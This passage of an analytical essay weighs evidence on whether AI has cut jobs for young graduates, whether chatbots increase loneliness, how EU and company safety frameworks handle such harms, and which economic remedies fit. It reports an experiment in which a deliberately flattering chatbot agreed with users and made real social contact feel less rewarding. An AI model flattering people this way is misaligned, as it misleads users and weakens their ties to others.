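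Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate, to study unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. In June, July and August 2026, their unemployment rate was 7.3%. It was 6.3% in the summer of 2022 and 7.8% in the summer of 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). They found no significant increase in these graduates' unemployment relative to people of the same age without degrees or to graduates aged 30 to 49.

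They also checked whether discouraged graduates were missing from the official rate, which counts people without work only if they have recently looked for it. Adding those who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this wider measure didn't jump in 2026 either. They found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher among graduates in occupations where remote work was more available. This fits the New York Fed's explanation, though it doesn't show that remote work caused the difference.

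Both studies can be right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs in particular occupations at a fixed set of firms, while Fairlie and Wu count graduates across the country who are without work, whatever job they wanted. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a hospital's billing office or a bar lowers the first count without raising the second.

Unemployment would also rise by much less than the size of the gap suggests. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people who want to work, 530 have exposed jobs, 400 have less exposed jobs and 70 are unemployed. If exposed jobs fall by 11% and the others grow by 10%, about 472 people have exposed jobs and 440 have less exposed ones. The gap is 19%, but unemployment rises only from 7% to 8.8%. If the extra 18 people found work at firms outside the payroll sample, unemployment wouldn't rise at all.

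Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence that graduate unemployment did not surge suddenly in summer 2026. It is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect since 2022, because three of the earlier summers they use for comparison came after ChatGPT's release, when a gradual effect would already have been present. A household survey also reaches relatively few graduates in their early twenties, so it can miss a modest change.

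Other figures show a poor job market for graduates but don't identify the cause. In June 2026 the unemployment rate was 5.7% for recent graduates and 4.1% for all workers, according to New York Fed figures that OPB reported. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) puts the rate for new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Published rates for graduates vary with the ages and months that researchers include. Some graduates who find work may be settling for lesser jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) finds that employment has grown in the occupations that young graduates tend to enter, but that the share of young graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has edged up over the past three years.

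### Danish employers with and without chatbots

If AI is why firms are hiring fewer young people, firms that use it should have cut back more than firms that don't. Researchers can't test this with ADP's American payroll data, because ADP removes the firms' identities. Humlum and Vestergaard could test it in Denmark, where they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, journalists and office clerks.

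Danish data show the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not reduced their hiring of young workers any more than other workplaces had, even when the employer also paid for a chatbot and trained people to use it. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people almost as cheaply as American ones, so rigid employment law doesn't explain the lack of change.

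This is the strongest evidence that something other than AI caused at least the early part of the decline, but it has limits. The employment records end in December 2024, before much of the progress in AI agents and before the American gap reached its present size. Chatbot use also differed less between the two sets of workplaces than their policies did. About 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where the employer did nothing to promote it, compared with 93% where the employer combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training. And a firm without chatbots might stop recruiting because it expects AI to reduce the number of people it needs soon, or because a rival that uses AI has taken its customers. Comparing firms with and without chatbots would then miss some of AI's effect.

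The content of people's jobs did change. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI's output or fitting it into the firm's routines, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work. The new tasks are small examples of what optimists expect. They also show how AI could change an occupation considerably before it affects employment figures.

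### The labour market as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale University studies whether Americans are moving between occupations faster than they did when earlier technologies arrived. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in occupations exposed to AI should fall. That share hardly changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the researchers wrote in an October 2025 article for Brookings. Their June 2026 update again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The mix of occupations has changed somewhat faster than it did in the months after earlier technologies arrived, but the pattern is broadly similar to what happened as computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

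That comparison is close to a direct test of the claim that AI is transforming work unusually fast, and the evidence so far is against that claim. But a measure of the whole workforce can't detect a problem that affects only beginners. In the payroll sample, workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of all jobs, and in 2022, 57% of their jobs were in the two groups most exposed to AI. An 11% fall in those exposed jobs amounts to less than 0.7% of total employment. The Yale results and the payroll study are therefore compatible, and both contradict the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment.

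*The Capability Transfer* reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attribute most of young people's difficulties in the job market to a cooling economy and a long-standing mismatch between their skills and the available jobs. Both give AI a small role at most. However, one British study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that firms with high exposure to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

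The clearest signs of displacement come from freelance work, where clients can stop placing orders without notice or redundancy pay. Studies cited in the same report found that within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Other research found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. Higher interest rates don't obviously explain this shift from translators to programmers. But freelancers on these platforms are a small and unusually exposed part of the workforce, so their losses are weak evidence of how many employees will lose work.

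### Layoff announcements and workers' own accounts

Company announcements that credit AI for job cuts are among the weakest evidence that AI caused them. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, looks better to investors if it presents layoffs as a sign of technical progress. Fairlie and Wu report that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called AI a convenient scapegoat for cuts and said that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs that firms were eliminating, though he has his own reasons to defend the technology. Other companies may instead avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering customers or staff.

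Even an honest announcement of job cuts records only the posts a firm plans to cut. It doesn't show whether the firm would have cut them anyway, whether it later rehires, or how many people other firms employ because of AI. It also misses reduced hiring, the main way the payroll study found AI affecting employment, because companies don't announce decisions not to hire. According to SIEPR, personnel managers say they see AI's effects more in merged roles and vacancies that firms decide not to fill than in dismissals.

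Surveys of workers have similar problems. In a 2026 survey by Dixon, about 3% of workers reported having lost a job to AI. People who lose a job rarely see the discussions that led to it, and may accept their employer's explanation or borrow one from the news. Because the percentage is so low, a few mistaken answers can change it greatly. If 30 of 1,000 respondents report losing a job to AI and 20 of them are wrong, the true figure is 1%. Surveys can also undercount losses, because workers whose firm lost a contract to a competitor that uses AI may never learn why. They also miss graduates who can't find a first job, since those graduates have not lost one.

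## Isolation: whether chatbots differ from television, the internet and social media

Americans were spending more time alone well before ChatGPT was released, so chatbots can't have started the trend. Participants in the American Time Use Survey, which the US government runs, account for a whole day, including who was with them. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness cited figures from the survey showing that average time alone rose from 285 minutes a day in 2003 to 309 in 2019 and 333 in 2020. Time with friends in person fell from 60 minutes in 2003 to 20 in 2020. The pandemic explains much of the change between 2019 and 2020, but half of the rise in time alone came earlier.

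These diaries count an evening of texting friends as time alone, and they don't record whether the person felt lonely. They also can't show what causes isolation. Researchers have blamed several technologies in turn, but the evidence against each is weaker than people tend to assume when they say that television or social media had the same effect as AI.

### The case against television, the internet and Facebook

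The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that television was probably a major cause of the decline of American clubs, church groups and dinner parties. The share of American homes with a television rose from about 10% in 1950 to about 90% by the end of that decade. In Putnam's survey data, each extra hour of viewing a day was associated with roughly 10% less of most kinds of civic activity. His best guess was that television and other electronic entertainment explained about a quarter of the decline. But people who are ill or have few friends may watch more television because they are already isolated.

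Places where television arrived late provide better evidence. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her team studied a Canadian town they called Notel, which had no reception until 1973. Two years after television came, residents were taking part in fewer community activities. The economist Benjamin Olken (2009) compared Indonesian villages where mountains blocked the signal to different degrees. Where reception was better, people spent more time on television and radio, took part in fewer social activities and trusted others less. Television therefore probably kept some people at home, but Putnam's estimate of its effect in the United States is still a guess.

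The internet also seemed at first to isolate people. In 1995 and 1996, the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues gave households in Pittsburgh computers and internet access, then followed 169 people through their first year or two online. Heavier users began talking less with their families, their social circles shrank, and they grew lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this the "Internet paradox" (1998) because people were using the internet largely to communicate. The study had no comparison group without internet access.

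In their 2002 follow-up of 208 people from the same project, most of the harm had faded. A new sample of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television generally benefited from going online. The benefits went mainly to extraverts and people with plenty of social support, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse.

Social media is the only one of these technologies that researchers have randomly assigned large numbers of people to give up. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,743 Facebook users and randomly chose some of those willing to give it up for four weeks for a modest payment. Quitting freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect, with the clearest improvements in happiness, life satisfaction,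 depression and anxiety rather than loneliness. In a larger experiment before the 2020 US election, with about 35,000 people, giving up Facebook for six weeks improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and giving up Instagram improved it by 0.04.

Facebook may also do harm for reasons that have little to do with lost company. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) studied its effect on mental health as it opened to one American college after another from 2004. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their college, and the evidence pointed to unflattering comparisons with other students as the cause. Chatbots don't show users their peers' lives in this way, so even if both technologies make people unhappy, they might do so for different reasons.

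### Replacing a person and taking up time

Television and chatbots can both take up time that a person might have spent with someone else, but a chatbot can also remove the reason for seeking someone out. Suppose a woman has had a bad argument at work and would normally phone her sister and talk for forty minutes. If she watches a drama instead, she may still want to talk when it ends. If she spends ten minutes describing the argument to a chatbot that asks questions and takes her side, she may no longer feel the need to phone.

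If technology isolates people by taking up their time, the harm should grow with the hours they spend on it. But if it replaces a person they would have talked to, a few minutes of use at that moment could matter more than an evening of idle use. Researchers would then need to measure how often people turn to a chatbot when they would otherwise have turned to someone else.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested something close to the sister's phone call. They asked 592 people to discuss a personal situation with an AI system and then to imagine raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Some got a flattering system that agreed with them, and others got a neutral one. Those who had talked to the flattering system felt more strongly (by 0.26 standard deviations) that they had already discussed the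 matter enough, and they expected to need more effort to make the other person understand.

In a three-week version with 1,364 people, those who talked to the flattering system rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those who talked to the neutral one. An undemanding AI system may therefore make human company feel less rewarding, but over the three weeks the first group spent just as much time with other people as the second. Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, because flattery would matter most there.

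Machines stood in for people long before ChatGPT. In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described "para-social" relationships, in which viewers felt they knew a television presenter who had never heard of them and couldn't answer them. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's program Eliza imitated a therapist by turning users' statements into questions, without understanding them. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, recalls that people spent hours telling it their secrets. Today's chatbots work by a new mechanism compared with television or Facebook. They are closer to Eliza, which was a curiosity, but they work well enough for everyday use.

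The difference also affects whether the harm from chatbots would fade, as the internet's did. Kraut and colleagues suggested one possible reason for the recovery: more of people's friends and relatives had come online, so the internet became a better way to reach them. Wider use of a chatbot can't have that effect, because its users talk to the chatbot rather than to each other.

Wider use of chatbots could make isolation worse. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that relationships are reciprocal, so when one person turns to a chatbot, friends and family lose company too. They connect this to Putnam's argument that trust and mutual help depend on people taking part in social life. An experiment that gives chatbots to scattered individuals would miss this loss because their friends and family would not be part of the experiment.

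### Isolation through lost jobs and remote work

AI could also isolate people who never talk to it, by eliminating the jobs where they see colleagues. There is fairly strong evidence that losing a job reduces social contact. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half, although the library had stopped charging for them. Jennie Brand and Sarah Burgard (2008) followed people who had finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957 and found that those who lost a job in mid-career later took part in fewer social groups. Losing a job close to retirement had no such effect.

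Remote work can be lonely as well. When the Chinese travel company Ctrip randomly selected volunteers from its call centres to work from home for nine months, they got more done. Given the choice afterwards, about half went back to the office, and loneliness was a common reason. But remote work spread because of the pandemic and video calls, and AI would be responsible only for any isolation it added.

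People who lose their jobs to AI miss their colleagues just as they would if they had lost their jobs in a recession. Employment data show little displacement so far, so AI can't yet have isolated many people this way. The people most likely to have been affected are young people whom firms never hired because of AI, who would miss the friends they might have made at a first job.

### What happens when researchers give people a chatbot

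People often feel less lonely straight after talking to a chatbot. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues tested this in five experiments with adults they recruited online, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Talking to a caring companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, while YouTube, video games and social media did little. A general AI assistant helped only slightly. The companion seemed to help mainly because people felt it had listened to them.

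The study by De Freitas and colleagues is one of the few direct comparisons between chatbots and older media, and the chatbot did better. It also supports the claim that chatbots work differently, because a chatbot's ability to respond lets it comfort someone and might also let it replace a friend. But the study measured relief over a day and a week, so it doesn't show what happens with long-term use.

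In a longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The games were a good comparison because they also involved typing alone on a device. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with social life) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

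With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of nearly half a standard deviation or more. It is good evidence against a large effect in either direction, but it could easily have missed a small one. Two results count against the idea that a chatbot quickly reduces people's desire for company. Replika users reported a stronger wish for someone to talk to than the word-game players after one and two weeks, though not after three. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also reports that, in a follow-up four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

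Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) compared texting a chatbot with texting a person. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others texted Sam, a chatbot that the team had instructed to act as a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

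Sam did put students in a better mood and expressed more empathy than the human partners, but the students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to look after someone else. A fellow student can also suggest meeting for lunch, and a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details with their partners. As Petrova notes, the pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, which may have given them an advantage over Sam, and most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with.

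One trial did find a lasting benefit. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to either an app called Flourish or a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups over the six weeks, as one would expect when students settle into a term, but it fell slightly faster among those with the app. Flourish contains a chatbot that recommends activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation, so the improvement may have come from the people whom students approached on its advice. Students on the waiting list had no comparable activity, and merely taking part in a programme can make people report feeling better. Two of the researchers work for the company behind the app, and a third, De Freitas, owns shares in it.

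### Trials in which everyone used a chatbot

The largest trials compare one kind of chatbot use with another. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of communication mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or anything the user liked).

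In March 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who used text, and that people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. But the abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, says that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. The earlier differences depended on adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, which the conditions also influenced.

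Because every group used ChatGPT, the lack of a difference between groups doesn't mean that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell a little over the four weeks. Without a group that had no chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't say whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays or the season, caused these changes.

They also found that people who chose to use ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end. The trial did not randomly assign how long people used it beyond the five-minute minimum, so this is a correlation. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both talk to ChatGPT more and be lonelier by the fourth. People used it for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial included few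 of the heavy users who worry researchers most.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, directly adjusted an AI model's internal activity to vary how strongly it tried to befriend people. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. At first, people rated the friendlier versions as 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had the friendlier versions were sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future.

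The friendlier versions had no discernible effect on social health, a measure that combined loneliness and contact with others. The estimate was precise enough to rule out more than a very small harm from friendliness itself. But like Fang and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots with other chatbots. Their results suggest that people can grow attached to an AI system within a month without becoming more isolated than those who talk to a less friendly one. They don't show whether the attachment displaces friendships over several years.

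### People who already use chatbots for company

Longer studies have to follow people who choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (*Psychological Science*, 2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They looked at whether a change in someone's social use of chatbots predicted a later change in loneliness, and whether loneliness predicted later use.

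The answer depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted more chatbot use to a similar degree. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict any loss of connection. Both measures therefore support only the finding that lonelier people go on to use chatbots more.

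A single question can detect a change in feeling that a broad scale averages out, but a bad day can also distort a single answer more than it distorts a scale score. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and that he wouldn't call them a spiral, because other events in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more inclined to use a chatbot.

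Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. The researchers focused on people who may be more vulnerable. Fewer than 12% of users said companionship was their main reason for using the service, yet about half described their chatbots in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, heavier use was associated with lower well-being, and this link was strongest for those who came for companionship. Heavy users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful had high well-being.

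The headline of Stanford HAI's article suggests that companions may make vulnerable users lonelier, but a single survey can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Zhang and colleagues therefore surveyed Character.AI users again about a year after a first survey. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. After the researchers controlled for time with others, the remaining link between chatbot use and well-being was no longer statistically significant, as would be expected if chatbots replace time with people.

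The study can't establish the order of events, however, because Zhang and colleagues asked about time with others only in the second survey. Someone who moved to a new city between the surveys might have lost touch with friends before turning to chatbots. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered both surveys, partly because many had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively and reported lower well-being than those who didn't.

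### Taking AI away for two weeks

The strongest evidence that AI adds to loneliness comes from people who mostly use it for practical tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, including Kraut, used the method of the Facebook experiments in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for one day or fourteen, with a browser extension blocking the main services. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the team collected.

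Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, enough to make a person of average loneliness less lonely than about 54% of people. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. The fourteen-day group also saw other people in person more often and was still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. Their general emotional state didn't improve, and they worked about as many hours as the one-day group.

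Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Of those in the fourteen-day group who described their social lives, about 8% mentioned turning to people in this way, about 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, and 42% had noticed little or no change.

The result has limitations. Participants knew they had given up AI, so some may have made an effort to see people or reported the improvement they expected. All had said beforehand that they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample leaves out people who felt they couldn't do without it. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, who stood to earn far more for taking part. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar estimates when they adjusted for the uneven dropout,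 but such adjustments can't account for every reason people left.

The effect was no larger for people who spent more time on ChatGPT each day, but it was larger for those who had had an account longer. If AI isolated people mainly by taking up their time, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. The finding fits better with the idea that people lose the habit of asking one another for help.

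But that mechanism is not new. Satellite navigation replaced many conversations with strangers about directions, and search engines let people look things up instead of asking a knowledgeable friend. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier technologies also let people manage tasks alone, and suggest that AI may extend this to many more activities. The experiment with the clearest sign of harm so far therefore supports the claim that AI differs from earlier technologies in scale. The evidence for the new mechanism, in which an AI companion takes a friend's place, is mostly correlational.

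The effect is about as small as those in the Facebook experiments, although they aren't strictly comparable because they measured different outcomes. It is also compatible with the trials that found no effect from giving people a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano's trial was far too small to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. Adding ten minutes of conversation to someone's day also differs from removing a tool they have consulted about everything for a year.

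### Whether failing to relieve loneliness amounts to causing it

In Li and colleagues' trial, a chatbot did no more for loneliness than a one-sentence journal. The trial did not show that the chatbot made anyone lonelier, and UBC reports that the team warned against reading it that way. However, a chatbot that doesn't relieve loneliness could still harm people who use it instead of something that would.

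A chatbot that doesn't relieve loneliness can still do harm if people use it instead of something that would. In Li and colleagues' trial, texting a fellow student lowered loneliness by about 7 percentage points more than texting the chatbot Sam. A student who texts Sam instead of a fellow student therefore misses out on that reduction, while one who texts Sam instead of writing in a journal loses nothing. If one in ten students who text Sam would otherwise have texted a fellow student, the average loss is 0.7 points. If half would have, it is 3.5. The trial can't show which figure is closer, because the researchers chose each student's activity.

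Some people would otherwise spend the evening alone. Dunn suggests that companion chatbots might help people who are more isolated than students, such as some elderly adults. For them, even an hour's relief of the kind De Freitas and colleagues found could be a real gain, provided that it doesn't discourage them from accepting human company.

None of these experiments took chatbot companions away from people who had relied on them for years, and such a trial could easily give misleading results. Someone who had let friendships lapse while confiding in a chatbot would probably become lonelier in the first two weeks without it, so the chatbot would appear to have been good for them even if using it had caused them to lose their friends.

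## Whether the label changes what should be done

Lawmakers who think a chatbot isolates its users can require changes to the chatbot. When a firm recruits fewer trainees because software makes its existing staff more productive, there is no comparable product to change. The practical effect of calling these harms AI risks therefore depends on who has to act on the label and what they can do about the harm.

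### Legal and company risk lists

In the European Union, the label can create duties. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers them a voluntary way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a provider identifies and analyses a new model's risks before release and reduces any that are too high, repeating the process until all are acceptable.

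Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Job loss, inequality and isolation are not among them, but the companies must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include risks to "economic security" and "public mental health" and risks from concentration of power. A company could list mass unemployment or loneliness under these headings.

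It would first have to show that the risk is specific to capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The AI Act sets that condition, and the independent experts who led the drafting want regulators to apply it strictly. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they say they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. They worried that hundreds of models would soon exceed the amount of computing at which the Act presumes a systemic risk.

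This condition separates the three effects largely without regard to how serious they are. Mass displacement by machines that could do nearly all paid work might qualify, because such machines would need frontier capabilities. But a companion chatbot running on a two-year-old model can still keep someone from calling a friend, and firms could go on replacing staff for years with models that are no longer the most advanced.

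OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company wants to focus on dangers it must prepare for in advance. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

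These criteria don't mention jobs or loneliness, but slow social harms would not easily meet them. Job loss could be severe enough, since four million workers each losing $50,000 a year would together lose $200 billion a year. It is less clear whether that counts as economic damage, because their employers might gain as much. Job loss could also be net new, because OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if older tools could not have produced it at the same scale or cost. The last criterion is harder to meet, because unemployment usually builds up over months or years and governments have ways to relieve it. Job loss is also difficult to measure in advance, because no laboratory test can show how many employers will stop hiring in the way that one can show whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen.

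OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with EU and Californian law, covers only the four risks in the European code. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from "a single incident". Job cuts at ten thousand firms, with ten posts lost at each, would not fit that description. Other leading developers drew up similar lists. In 2025, Anthropic's policy set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, and Google DeepMind's also covered cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

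A company may still work on harms that it leaves off such a list. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) put "Workforce and economic transition" under resilience, apart from safety. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests for new models. Its main list may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. But the headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, still cover containing models, testing and monitoring their behaviour, and preventing misuse.

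### General remedies and AI-specific ones

Most proposed remedies for job loss and inequality would not involve AI developers' safety teams. These remedies rest on different assumptions about AI.

| Remedy | Sense of "distinct" it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | None |
| Retraining | None, but other jobs must remain |
| Competition law | None, unless AI gives large firms a new kind of advantage |
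| Tax on wealth or capital | None if the aim is to reduce today's inequality; mechanism if the aim is to prepare for full automation |
| Tax on computing or AI use | Cause: AI adds to a harm that its users don't pay for |
| Slower deployment | Scale: the same change would do less damage if it took longer |
| Rules for companion chatbots | Mechanism and remedy |

Officials can pay unemployment insurance without deciding whether trade or technology caused a layoff, but a programme for a single cause requires that decision. For decades, until Congress let it lapse in 2022, the US programme Trade Adjustment Assistance offered retraining and longer benefits to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Officials had to decide in each case whether imports had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. A version for AI would require a similar decision about AI's role, and economists with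 payroll records for millions of workers can't agree on its effect even for whole occupations.

A remedy that ignores the cause can miss the people who need it. American unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings, so it excludes graduates who have never had a job. In the payroll data, the people AI may have harmed most are young applicants whom firms never hired. Extending support to first-time jobseekers would help these applicants, as well as people seeking their first job in any ordinary recession.

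Retraining fails if AI can do the new job before the worker has finished learning it. Competition law can stop one company from dominating AI and lower prices. It would help less with full automation, because competing firms would all replace their staff and the income would still go to whoever owned the machines.

A tax on computing raises the highest wage an employer will pay a person to do the same work. In the earlier example, a server answered customers' calls for $2 each. A 50% tax would raise that to $3, so an employer would pay a person who answers one call an hour up to $3 an hour instead of $2. But a hospital that used AI to examine more scans without laying anyone off would also pay the tax, while a firm that replaced its clerks with older software or cheaper staff abroad might not.

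The case for a low rate is better. A 5% tax would mainly deter automation that saves less than about 5%. Society would lose little if firms didn't adopt such "so-so" technology, because it adds little to output.

Slower deployment helps when the damage comes from speed, because it gives an occupation time to shrink as people retire. If people eventually had no other work to do, slowing down would only give governments more time to prepare. Schneier and Sanders, who blame market incentives for much of the harm, oppose slowing AI. They argue that research pauses and bans on new data centres leave those incentives in place, and that China's success with open-weight models shows that scaling back deployment is futile. Foreign competition is a strong objection to slowing deployment at a software exporter, but a weaker one at a hospital's billing office, because the hospital isn't competing with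 China for patients.

### Whether to tax capital

The best remedy for inequality may depend on whether AI has already changed how capital affects wages. Trammell and Patel want a global, steeply progressive tax on capital to keep inequality from becoming extreme under full automation. They accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would then depend on how much people saved and invested in machines.

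Albrecht replies that workers would bear the cost for as long as the economy needs them. People invest only if the return after tax is worth waiting for. When a tax reduces that return, they invest less, and capital becomes scarcer until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. Investors then earn the same return after tax as before, while workers have less equipment and lower wages. A global agreement would stop investors from moving their money to another country, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

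Suppose an economy produces 100, the government takes 20% of income from capital, and investors require the same return after the tax as they earned before it. The pre-tax return must rise by 25%, since 80% of 1.25 is 1. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, and ignoring depreciation, the economy eventually settles as follows.

| Capital's share of income | Wages without the tax | Wages with the tax | Wages plus all the tax revenue |
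|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 66.7 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| 60% | 40.0 | 28.6 | 37.2 |

Workers are worse off even if the government gives them all the tax revenue, and they lose more in the second economy, where capital earns a larger share. A government that raised the tax steadily as automation advanced could therefore do the most harm shortly before the tax became useful. This result assumes that investors won't accept any lower return. Albrecht considers this reasonable in the long run but admits that it could be wrong. If rich people kept saving despite a lower return, some of the tax would fall on them.

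Under full automation, wages no longer depend on how much people invest. If each new machine adds the same output however many there already are, investing less doesn't raise the return on machines either. Suppose capital earns 95 and workers earn 5. Owners earn a 10% return each year and spend 4% of their wealth, so it grows by 6%. A 20% tax on their income cuts that growth to 4%. After fifty years, capital income is about 7 times its original level instead of 18 times, an enormous loss of output. But people who own no capital, who would otherwise have only their 5 in wages, could also share tax revenue of 19 in the first year and about 135 after fifty years.

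Albrecht doubts that the tax would work even then, because capital that can multiply and move easily can also escape taxation. That is a good reason to worry about the revenue. But his argument about wages no longer applies, because it depends on workers needing the capital that investors withhold.

The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Most evidence suggests that workers still benefit from investment, so Albrecht's objection fits today's economy better. Trammell and Patel's argument is stronger if the economy is fully automated. Their tax is a general remedy, since it would apply to factories and office blocks as well as to AI, but their case for it relies on AI creating a new mechanism.

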